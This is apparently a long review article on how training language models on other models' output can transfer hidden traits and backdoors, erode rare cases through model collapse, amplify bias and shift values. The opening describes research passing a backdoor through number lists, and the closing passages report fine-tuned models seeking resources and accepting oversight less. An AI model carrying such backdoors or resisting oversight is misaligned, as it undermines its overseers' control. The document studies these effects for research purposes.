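The French result matters because a backdoor normally seems to need its trigger somewhere in the student's prompts, and this student's data contained neither names nor French. But the researchers made the transfer easier by keeping only the half of the number lists most typical of the teacher and by training on the teacher's probabilities. When they trained on text alone, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the French rate peaked at 17%. Feng and colleagues could not pass on this backdoor with full fine-tuning at any learning rate they tried.

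A student may also acquire a trait that differs from its teacher's. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes moves further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own, so a test for the exact trait could miss the change.

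Few tests resemble commercial training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer than most by using a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a judge model scores the student model's attempts. The student wrote nonsense syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. Although the student never trained on anything the judge had written, its preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 variations of the experiment. The shifts were small. A mid-sized one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and students' actual choices of animal barely changed. Judges that favoured undesirable qualities, such as rudeness, also influenced students' answers.

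No one appears to have published a test of trait transfer through the whole process of training a leading model, with its varied data and several stages. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how relevant their results are to production. They expect larger datasets and some overlap in meaning to strengthen transfer, and Feng and colleagues' results support the expectation about dataset size. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research group FAR.AI, who reviewed the original study for Nature, told Live Science that he thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

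### What this means for reading the data

Reviewers who read training data can still catch explicit bias, dangerous instructions and some faint traces of meaning. They can't certify that a dataset is safe by reading it alone, because the same dataset may change one student model and leave another almost untouched. The number lists that made one Qwen student favor cats had very little effect on Llama, and nobody could have predicted either result from the lists alone. An auditor would also need to know which model wrote the data, which base model the student comes from, and how the developer plans to train it.

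Cleaning the data doesn't reliably stop traits from passing through it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students often acquired the trait from paraphrased data. It recommends "liminal training", which holds the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. This reduced the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student was meant to learn. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the same method lowered the student's final accuracy only from 55% to 49%, so most of the unintended ability still passed.

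Testing the models is more promising. Gisler and colleagues suggest examining the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output, which works if the developer knows what to look for and the teacher displays it. Tests of the student should use the prompts it was trained with, since Nief and colleagues' student, which had a preference for wolves, seemed almost normal without them. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait in nearly every student they tried by translating the weight changes in the student's adapter into words. Their method requires the weights of both the student and its base model, which an outside auditor who receives only a dataset would not have.

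## What repeated training on model output does to rare cases

Repeated training on model output can cause models to lose information, usually about rare cases first, such as an uncommon disease or a question that few people ask. This loss is the early stage of model collapse. It can happen at random or through systematic sharpening, and these two causes respond to different remedies.

### Random loss

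Any dataset is a finite sample, so it can miss a rare case by chance. If a case has frequency *p*, the probability that *n* independent examples contain no instance of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A case that occurs once in a thousand outputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample can't learn it, so the model's own output will lack the case too, and later generations can't recover it. Real losses are less absolute, because neural networks usually assign a little probability to things that weren't in their training data.

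*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) compares this process to genetic drift, in which a rare gene variant disappears from a small population by luck. On average, drift leaves a case's share unchanged. The one-in-a-thousand case has an average share of about 0.16% in the 63% of samples that contain it, so its expected share over all samples is still 0.1%. But it risks disappearing again in each new generation, while a common case is unlikely to disappear.

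With a larger dataset of 10,000 examples, the chance of missing the same case falls to about 1 in 22,000. But a dataset of any size can still miss rarer cases. A million examples have a 37% chance of not including a one-in-a-million case.

### Systematic sharpening

Sharpening does favour common cases. Developers often set a generator to prefer its likelier outputs, which tend to contain fewer mistakes. Suppose that each generation raises the odds of a case to the power 1.25:

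$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1.25}$$

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even likelier, so rare cases shrink with each generation of training on model output. With two possible outputs and a temperature of 0.8, a case with a 10% share falls to 6.0%, 3.1% and then 1.4% over three generations. Rarer cases shrink proportionally faster, and a 0.1% share falls to about 0.02% in a single generation. Generating more data doesn't prevent this, because the decline comes from the temperature setting rather than from chance.

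Now suppose that half of every training set is original data, in which the case keeps its 10% share. The table shows the case's share of the whole training set.

| Training set | Generated data only | Half original data |
|---|---|---|
| First (all original) | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Third | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| Fourth | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| In the long run | Approaches 0% | 6.8% |

These figures are illustrative, and the power of 1.25 is an assumption. In this example, original data limits the loss but doesn't reverse it. When the case's share of the training set settles at 6.8%, its share of the generated half is only 3.7%. If a tenth of the data were original instead of half, the case's share of the training set would settle near 1.5%. Original data also protects against random loss, because it still contains cases that the generated data misses by chance.

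Sharpening is not an unavoidable result of training a model on its own output. If the training examples are exact samples from the model's probabilities *p*(*y*), the average push on the model's parameters is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) traced the sharpening they observed to two common departures from this ideal. They had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell by 60% over four rounds. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. The rest came from top-p sampling, a setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. This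 setting left the model only one possible token at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds, so the sharpening reinforced itself. When the researchers removed both causes, entropy stayed flat, although they tried this combination only once.

An ordinary benchmark would not have shown the change. The model's accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its accuracy on the 20% of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

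### Replacing data or adding to it

The early experiments gave different results on how serious collapse is, largely because they treated old data differently. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, each time on the previous generation's output. The model became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

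They generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so sharpening probably contributed to their result. Their mathematical argument, however, concerns random loss. They proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of draws from the previous curve, the curve eventually narrows to a point and moves arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders, not because the rare cases at its edges disappear.

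In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the previous dataset with each generation's output, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the data collected so far. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one.

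Their analysis of a simple regression model explains the difference. Each generation introduces a new error. Under replacement these errors add up in full, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, which reduces its contribution to the squared error to 1/*i*². The total then has a ceiling:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

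The expected error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model, no matter how many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) found the same limit across a wider class of models.

Rare features can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

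Keeping all earlier data also means that each generation needs more computing power. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore let the pool of data grow but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose slowly and usually levelled off, ending between the results for replacement and full accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* found what looked like a similar plateau in a simulation but could not rule out that the error was still rising very slowly. Kazdan and colleagues also found that a little synthetic data could reduce error when real data was scarce, while any amount increased it when real data was plentiful.

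Most researchers now accept that keeping the original data prevents the worst outcomes. They still disagree about what harm synthetic data does when models don't collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation cannot make models better from one generation to the next, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to stop collapse. Shumailov and colleagues observed a mild decline with 10% original data, which seems to contradict the last claim, but they measured average performance over a few rounds. In the illustration above, a rare case still loses most of its frequency with 10% original data.

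### A comparison with real data

Most of these studies compare later generations with the first model, but a model can change just because its training continues. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of training on model output by training pairs of models. In each pair, one model trained only on its predecessor's output for five generations, while the other trained for just as long on fresh real text.

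By the fifth generation, perplexity on unseen real text was 2.13 times as high for the Pythia-160M model trained on synthetic data as for the one trained on real data. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the ratio was 1.46. The real-data control made a considerable difference for Pythia, because perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 even when the model was trained on real data. Without that control, synthetic data would have appeared responsible for a nearly threefold increase over the starting model.

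This is good evidence that model output itself does damage when it is the only training data. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because perplexity averages over all the text. Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once, so the difference between 2.13 and 1.46 could be due to chance as well as to the models' size or design.

### Reused random numbers

Part of the rapid collapse in some experiments may come from the random seed, a setting that fixes the random numbers a program uses to choose tokens. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every prompt the same random draws. If those draws happen to favour a certain phrase, it appears in many unrelated texts, and training on these texts makes the phrase more probable. If the researcher then reuses the seed, the same draws favour the phrase again, and it spreads further.

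In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) tested this by changing only the seeds. In one 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations when they reused the same seed, but only to 95% when they changed the seed for each generation. Across seven models, reusing the seed left between 4.5% and 38% of the sequences distinct, while using a separate seed for every request kept at least 98% distinct.

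Recursive training caused harm even with separate seeds. Of the eight models tested, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent models scored well on variety because their samples, though all nonsense, differed from one another.

Liu and Han also found signs of shared seeds in data that Kazdan and colleagues had released from their experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. How much this affected the published results is unknown, but shared seeds can't account for all of them, because the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data appeared in statistical simulations that used no language model. They also can't explain the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues reported, because ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

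### Models that train on each other's output

Outside the laboratory, a model's training data usually contains the output of several other models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a network in which each link carries synthetic data from one model to another. In their analysis, a small disturbance dies out if each model relies heavily enough on real data and the links do not amplify the disturbance too much. Loops matter because they can return an error to the model that introduced it. Even in a stable network, models that began with different real data become more alike.

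Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested whether models copy the style of one company's model when it writes most of their shared training data. Eight small models trained for five generations on a pool of their own texts, of which Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote between 12.5% (an equal share) and 90%. Raising Phi-2's share above 12.5% did not bring the other models closer to its writing. All eight drifted together towards a style with fewer words such as "the" and "of". With equal shares, the rate of such words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand.

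When Phi-2 generated 90% of the pool, the group fell about two and a half generations behind on this path, apparently because Phi-2 changed slowly. When a Qwen model generated half of the pool, the group did not slow down. Human text had a clearer effect. Compared with a pool that was half Phi-2 output and had no human text, a pool that was a quarter human text reduced the drift by 20%, and one that was half human text reduced it by 42%.

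The researchers' settings determined the direction of the drift. Penalties on repeated words made the models less likely to use "the" and "of". Without the penalties, such words became more common with each generation, and the models began to repeat themselves. Settings that a developer chooses to make individual answers read well can therefore determine what a whole group of models loses.

Each model in this experiment restarted from its original parameters in every generation, so influence could not build up inside it. Liu and Han suggest that this difference may explain why other studies, in which influence does build up, found models converging on each other. They also cite work showing that collapse speeds up when a fixed collection of text is divided among fewer models, each training only on its own part. A dominant supplier could still be harmful if its success reduces the number of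 independent models.

### When filtering protects rare cases and when it removes them

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates, and not everything a model writes reaches the public web. Riis analyses this selection with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If people publish whatever the models typically write, the text gradually loses any structure too long for those models to reproduce, but richer structure can survive indefinitely if people select for quality, correctness or novelty.

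Selecting for correctness can also remove useful data. A filter that keeps only finished proofs or working programs discards the failed attempts, which a later model may need in order to learn how to search for a solution or find a bug. Riis's models are far simpler than commercial ones, so the results indicate the direction of change but not its rate.

The effect of filtering depends on what the filter compares the data with. If a hospital can't pool its records with others and keeps only synthetic records that resemble its own patients, it discards conditions that are rare locally but matter elsewhere. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that this kind of filtering makes collapse faster. They reduced the damage by building a shared reference from several organisations without exchanging the raw records.

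Even a check on rare categories can be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, adding random disturbances to some of the synthetic images between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the real data. The disturbances had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made genuine bags less typical. Counting only the images labelled as bags would not have revealed the loss of typical bags.

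### How closely these loops resemble practice

Commercial training differs from most of these experiments in ways that protect rare cases. NVIDIA labels a little under half of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data as synthetic, so the model does not depend on generated text alone. Much of the synthetic data for Arcee AI's Trinity Large is reworded web pages, and a faithful rewording keeps a page's unusual facts. In datasets of trillions of tokens, only extremely rare cases are likely to be lost by chance.

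Sharpening is harder to rule out, because some quality filters cause it. NVIDIA's majority vote on repeated answers is one example. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives one of them 30% of the time. If the model answers nine times, that answer would win the vote only about 10% of the time. This is useful for a multiplication problem, where the majority is usually right. On a question about which reasonable people differ, it would make the minority view much rarer.

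The experiments also provide little evidence of how fast losses would accumulate in practice. Kazdan and colleagues' largest model has 27 billion parameters, compared with Nemotron's 550 billion, and most of the other models described here are much smaller. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a leading model goes through several generations with normal filtering and mixing. It is even unclear what would count as a generation, because Nemotron was trained on output from several companies' models, which had themselves been trained partly on output from other models.

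Developers could look for losses directly by testing each new model on a fixed set of rare cases, including ones about small social groups or unusual safety problems. The usual averages can't replace this test, as the missing glasses and the stable count of bags show.

The remedy also depends on developers recognising original data. Liu and Han cite an industry analysis of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Many of the flagged pages may be mostly human work, and such detectors make mistakes. Still, a developer who adds recent web pages as "real" data may be adding more model output. In the earlier illustration, if half of the supposedly original data came from the same sharpened generator, the rare case would settle near 3.8% instead of 6.8%.

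## How bias arises when nobody intends it

Training a model on another model's output often makes it more biased, although some experiments found no change and others found less bias. Bias here means a measurable difference between a model's behaviour and a stated standard, so whether a model counts as biased depends on the standard chosen. If nine in ten of the nurses in a model's invented biographies are women, that may match a country's workforce but not an equal split between men and women.

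The unintended biases that researchers have measured come mainly from four sources. A student model can inherit a skew from its teacher. Common patterns can crowd out rare ones. A judge model can favour a certain style, or text that resembles its own. When a model invents people, it can fall back on stereotypes.

### Bias inherited from the teacher

A teacher model's bias is sometimes visible in the text it generates. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 news articles by human writers. Instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as teachers, showed a consistent political bias and differed sharply from base models. They also showed political bias when classifying articles, so they would make unreliable filters for political slant.

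Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether students become more biased than the model they started from. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then generated a synthetic set of biographies, the next model trained on that set, and the process ran for five rounds. After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap for a profession *c* is

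$$\text{gap}_c = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{man}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{woman})$$

If a model recognises 75% of male nurses and 90% of female nurses, the gap is −15 percentage points. The overall score uses the squares of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so about half of the text was still written by humans. In the other, the model was given a profession and three real examples and wrote a new biography. The researchers also varied which model they trained, either training the latest one further or going back to the same earlier version each time.

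| Starting point for each round | Synthetic biographies | Gender gap after one round | Gender gap after five rounds | General knowledge score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Continued from real ones | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Latest model | Invented | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Same earlier version | Continued from real ones | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Same earlier version | Invented | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

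Before any synthetic training, the gap was 13.2 and the general knowledge score was 42.1%. The gap stayed at about 11 to 13 in a model that trained repeatedly on human biographies, so synthetic text probably caused most of the increase. Existing gaps widened for several professions. For example, the model found it even easier to recognise nurses' biographies when they were about women, and professors' biographies when they were about men.

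In three of the four versions, at least half of the final increase appeared after a single round, so a developer who uses a teacher's output only once could still see much of the effect.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness worsens before the usual signs of collapse appear. This holds for the first round in the first row, when the gap widened and general knowledge barely changed. By the fifth round the model had lost ten points of general knowledge, which a developer would probably notice. The researchers also point out that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. Not every measure of bias got worse. On a test that compares stereotyped sentences with near-identical alternatives, the model favoured the stereotype 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end.

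### Common patterns crowding out rare ones

Recursive training tends to remove rare cases, which creates bias when those cases are people. In an early demonstration, *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators, each on its predecessor's images, along with classifiers that learned from earlier classifiers' labels. With a dataset of celebrity photographs, the share of one gender in the generated faces eventually fell to zero. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably.

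In the same experiment, classifiers appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when Wyllie and colleagues tested them against labels from the previous classifier. Tests against the original data showed that both accuracy and fairness had declined. A company that tests each new model only against its previous model's outputs could miss a similar decline.

A model can also change who supplies its data. If a chatbot serves one group badly, people in that group may stop using it, and the next model will learn from fewer of their requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this with American news articles. They reduced the share of left-leaning articles among the prompts in each round, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue the articles, and trained it further on those continuations.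 They then used a classifier to assess the political leaning of the model's continuations of a balanced set of articles.

The share of right-leaning continuations rose from 55.9% to 71.4% in three rounds. In a control that used real text with the same shrinking share of left-leaning articles, it reached only 59.8%, so most of the shift came from the synthetic text rather than the loss of left-leaning prompts. The difference was smaller when the researchers started from the base model each round, at 64.9% with synthetic text and 60.9% with real text. The researchers assumed the decline in left-leaning prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly real users would leave.

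The original dataset contained 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, yet the model leaned slightly right from the start and moved further right. Someone counting the articles would have expected a left-leaning model.

*Bias Amplification*, by a different team (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar rightward drift in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The team tried three remedies, including adding new data to the old data instead of replacing the old data. According to Holistic AI's summary of the research, also titled *Bias Amplification*, none of the remedies stopped the drift, even when they controlled model collapse. In the Llama experiments, keeping old data slowed the drift but didn't reverse it. Real data is the best-supported defence against collapse, but on this evidence it protects less well against political bias.

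### Judges that favour a style or their own output

When a judge model picks the best of several answers, as NVIDIA's did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, even a slight preference can change the training data. Suppose 20% of answers have a certain style, such as a confident tone, and the judge is 1.5 times as likely to choose an answer with that style as one without it. The style would appear in about 25% of the chosen answers. If each new model reproduced the mix it trained on and the same judge selected again, the share would reach about 31% and then 38%. A judge that always chose an answer with the style when one was available would raise the share from 20% to 59% in one round.

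Several studies have found that models rate their own writing too favourably. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined six models on translation, mathematics and writing under constraints, and found that all six favoured their own output. When the models criticised and revised their answers, the text became more fluent, but the bias grew. The bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate feedback from outside.

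This preference could affect people directly when both job applicants and employers use AI. FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which major models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who did not.

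Some apparent self-preference may be a response to quality, so it is useful to compare models' choices with people's. A 2024 study by Laurito and colleagues, described by the blog cognitivebleed in *AI Research Briefs*, found that GPT-3.5 chose its own text 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. Human evaluators also chose AI-written research abstracts 60% of the time, but they leaned towards human-written product descriptions. In the product tests, Llama-3-70B picked the first option 83% of the time. A developer can correct for this order effect by showing each pair in both orders.

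*Silencer* (2025) examined seven models that wrote test questions for one another. It found evidence that a model's own questions can favour it, but some models scored worse than they should have on model-written tests.

The preference might also extend to models related to the judge. A student trained on a judge's writing will probably come to write like it, so a developer who uses one model as both teacher and judge may mistake resemblance for progress. NVIDIA avoided the simplest version of this problem by using a Qwen-based judge for GLM-5's conversations. But two unrelated models can still favor the same style, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the shared bias.

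### Invented people

Developers often ask a model to invent users, patients or employees to add variety to a dataset. A prompt such as "a software engineer from a small town" leaves nearly every detail open, and the model tends to choose likely ones. A thousand people generated this way may have different names but live in much the same way.

The invented biographies that Proskurina and colleagues used give some evidence of the effect on student models. When each round started from the same earlier version, the gender gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9, while the model became slightly better at recognising professions. When training continued from the latest model, the gap reached 18.8 after two rounds and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model did about as well on four-option general knowledge questions as random guessing would. A model that guesses treats men and women alike, so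 the narrower gap was not an improvement. Short professional biographies are also much simpler than the detailed personas that some developers generate, which may leave more room for stereotypes.

Practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that they had trouble producing synthetic data that accurately depicted members of under-represented groups, even though they used it partly to reduce bias. The responsible-AI experts in the same study warned about stereotyping.

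Chaining several models can lose further detail. One model might invent a patient, a second write the patient's conversation with a doctor, and a third score the result. If the first model leaves out an unusual way of describing pain, the others are unlikely to restore it, and even if the first includes it, the third may reject it as an error.

### When bias stays the same or shrinks

The clearest mixed result comes from image data. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs in two datasets with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then trained models to match images with text or write captions. About half of the tests on the matching models showed no clear trend. In one set of search tests, the difference in accuracy between age groups widened, while the difference between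 lighter and darker skin stayed constant. Some gender gaps narrowed. One captioning model's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 as generated images replaced all the real ones, but another's began and ended at 2.2.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why generated images did not add more bias in their experiment. The original photographs were already heavily skewed, so generated images with a similar skew changed little. Stable Diffusion also produced many blurred faces, which hid people's age and gender from the models trained on them. The blurring would disappear with a better generator, so newer systems could have more bias than this experiment found.

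A gap can also shrink because everyone gets worse results. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained models on mathematical solutions the models had generated, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed while overall accuracy fell. Any report of a smaller gap should therefore also give the accuracy for each group.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) offers a more general explanation for the mixed results. It found that bias amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. This matches the difference between exact sampling and sharpening. If 70% of the engineers in a dataset are men, a model that samples in proportion roughly preserves the skew, while one that always gives the most likely answer makes every engineer it generates a man.

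### When balancing a dataset helps

Balancing, the remedy that Thakur and Hausenloy propose, works best when the generator can already depict the under-represented group well. Wyllie and colleagues tested it by generating extra images in each round and selecting from them to fill equal quotas, which made classifiers fairer on three of four datasets.

It failed on the fourth, FairFace, a set of faces from seven racial groups. Selection increased the number of young white women, but the first generator could not produce adequate faces of the other six groups, so large differences in accuracy remained. Quotas also require the generator to produce enough candidates from each group. Suppose a developer generates 125 images to fill a batch of 100, with a quota of 25 for each of four groups. If only 4% of the generator's images show one of the groups, the developer will have about five images of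 that group. The researchers' method fills the empty places at random from the remaining images, which are mostly of the majority.

Repeatedly choosing the same scarce group also passes errors in its images and labels through more rounds of training. Balancing groups on one measure can also obscure worse results on another. In an experiment with coloured digits, the rates at which two groups received the favourable label kept converging, but accuracy for the two groups began to diverge after about 15 rounds.

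Results look better for tables of personal records, where a developer can write the desired relationship into the generator. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, Tiwald and Ebert (2021) generated a version of American census data that limited the gender and racial biases in the original while keeping other relationships between the columns. They worked for MOSTLY AI, which sells synthetic data. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues that fair synthetic data lets its publisher guarantee that any model trained on it will be fair. Such a guarantee covers only the publisher's chosen definition of fairness, and it doesn't make the model more accurate for a group whose original records were poor.

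Wang and colleagues tested a remedy for bias in text. Their model wrote four continuations for each prompt, and a scoring rule selected one for fluency and similarity to the real article. The method also drew more examples from the group whose share was shrinking. It reduced political bias more than the four alternatives they tried. But the scoring rule relied on real articles, so a developer without good human examples of the group could not use the method in this form.

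Whitney and Norman base their warning about diversity-washing on a facial recognition evaluation they worked on. It used synthetic faces, which were a quick way to add people missing from ordinary photographs. But much of the diversity in real faces comes from cultural practices with their own meanings, which a generator's settings for skin tone or age don't capture. Sorting faces into fixed categories also misdescribes people who describe their own race or gender differently. Developers can use the resulting dataset to answer critics who ask how many faces it includes from each group, but those counts are little evidence of whether the system recognises those people.

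The problem is worse in evaluation than in training. Poor synthetic faces in training data may make a system inaccurate, but a test on real photographs can still reveal the fault. If the test faces are synthetic too, the system may score well, and a police force or an airport may then use it even though it fails on real people.

Developers can tell useful balancing from cosmetic balancing by measuring accuracy on real examples of the group before and after adding the synthetic data. This is hardest for the groups that most need balancing, because they have the fewest real examples. The validation set for one of Chen and colleagues' datasets contained 2,231 images of white people and 16 of Middle Eastern people. With 16 images, a single error changes the measured accuracy by more than six percentage points. For such groups, a developer would have to collect more real data to find out whether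 the synthetic data had helped.

### Whether "spontaneous" is the right word

Most of the measured effects have a more ordinary origin than Thakur and Hausenloy's term "spontaneous bias" suggests. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of bias: pre-existing bias comes from the training data, technical bias from choices in design and training, and emergent bias from the way people use a model. A political slant inherited from a teacher model is pre-existing bias, and a slant introduced by a judge's preferences is technical bias. In a simulation by Wang, Wu and colleagues, bias grew only if the starting model was already biased.

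Wyllie and colleagues' experiments are the best argument for calling this bias unintended. They found that fairness declined even in datasets that began without bias, and that the direction was hard to predict from the starting data. After many rounds, the generated digits merged into a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the class the researchers had labelled as favourable. The generated celebrity faces drifted towards the unfavourable class, although more of the original labels were favourable.

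In the position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that harmful bias follows directly from how these models work and that developers can't avoid it under current designs. He doesn't test this claim experimentally. If he is right, no language model can serve as an unbiased starting point, so experiments with real models can't show whether an unbiased model would stay unbiased.

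"Unintended" describes the evidence better than "spontaneous", and the difference affects what people can reasonably expect of developers. A developer can measure a teacher's slant or a judge's preferences before generating data. The less predictable effects, like those in the image experiments, will show up only in tests of the finished model.

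## Do a model's values shift when it is trained on model output?

Training on model output can change a model's values, and in one study it drastically weakened two models' refusals within about a hundred updates. Value drift means that the preferences or norms a model expresses or acts on change in ways its developers did not choose. Thakur and Hausenloy expect drift when models lose contact with real human interaction. The experiments point to more specific causes, such as the opinions in a teacher model's answers or a small shift that a training loop repeats many times.

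### What researchers can measure

Nobody can observe a model's values directly, so researchers test its behaviour instead. They mostly look at:

- stated opinions, such as whether the model supports or opposes immigration when a user asks about it;
- choices in dilemmas, such as whether it would take more access or resources than a task needs;
- compliance with harmful requests, meaning how often it answers a request it should refuse.

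Training can change some of a model's values without changing others. A model can become more neutral about immigration, for example, and still refuse dangerous requests as before. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that even two closely related kinds of choice changed by different amounts. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on subtly harmful medical advice and compared it with a version trained on correct advice. The model trained on harmful advice turned down extra resources and influence 43 percentage points less often, but its acceptance of human oversight fell by only 17 points. In an earlier trial covering seven such traits, the overall score did not change because the shift was concentrated in a few of them.

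Measured drift can also depend on whether the model reasons step by step before answering. Kaplan obtained those figures with reasoning switched off. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the first measure fell by 30 points without reasoning and about 1 point with it, so a developer who tested only with reasoning switched on would have missed almost all of the drop. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately with harmful examples, so although the result shows that a test can miss drift, it is not evidence about synthetic data.

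Small changes can also be noise, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Kaplan put the same questions to each unchanged model twice and typically found a difference of about 3 points. The smallest drift the test could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model, and detecting a drift half that size would take four times as many questions.

### Which stage of training sets a model's opinions

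Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced stated opinions through training. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The drift for a stance *s* on a topic *T* is the change in its average probability *v* between the start and end of a training stage:

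$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

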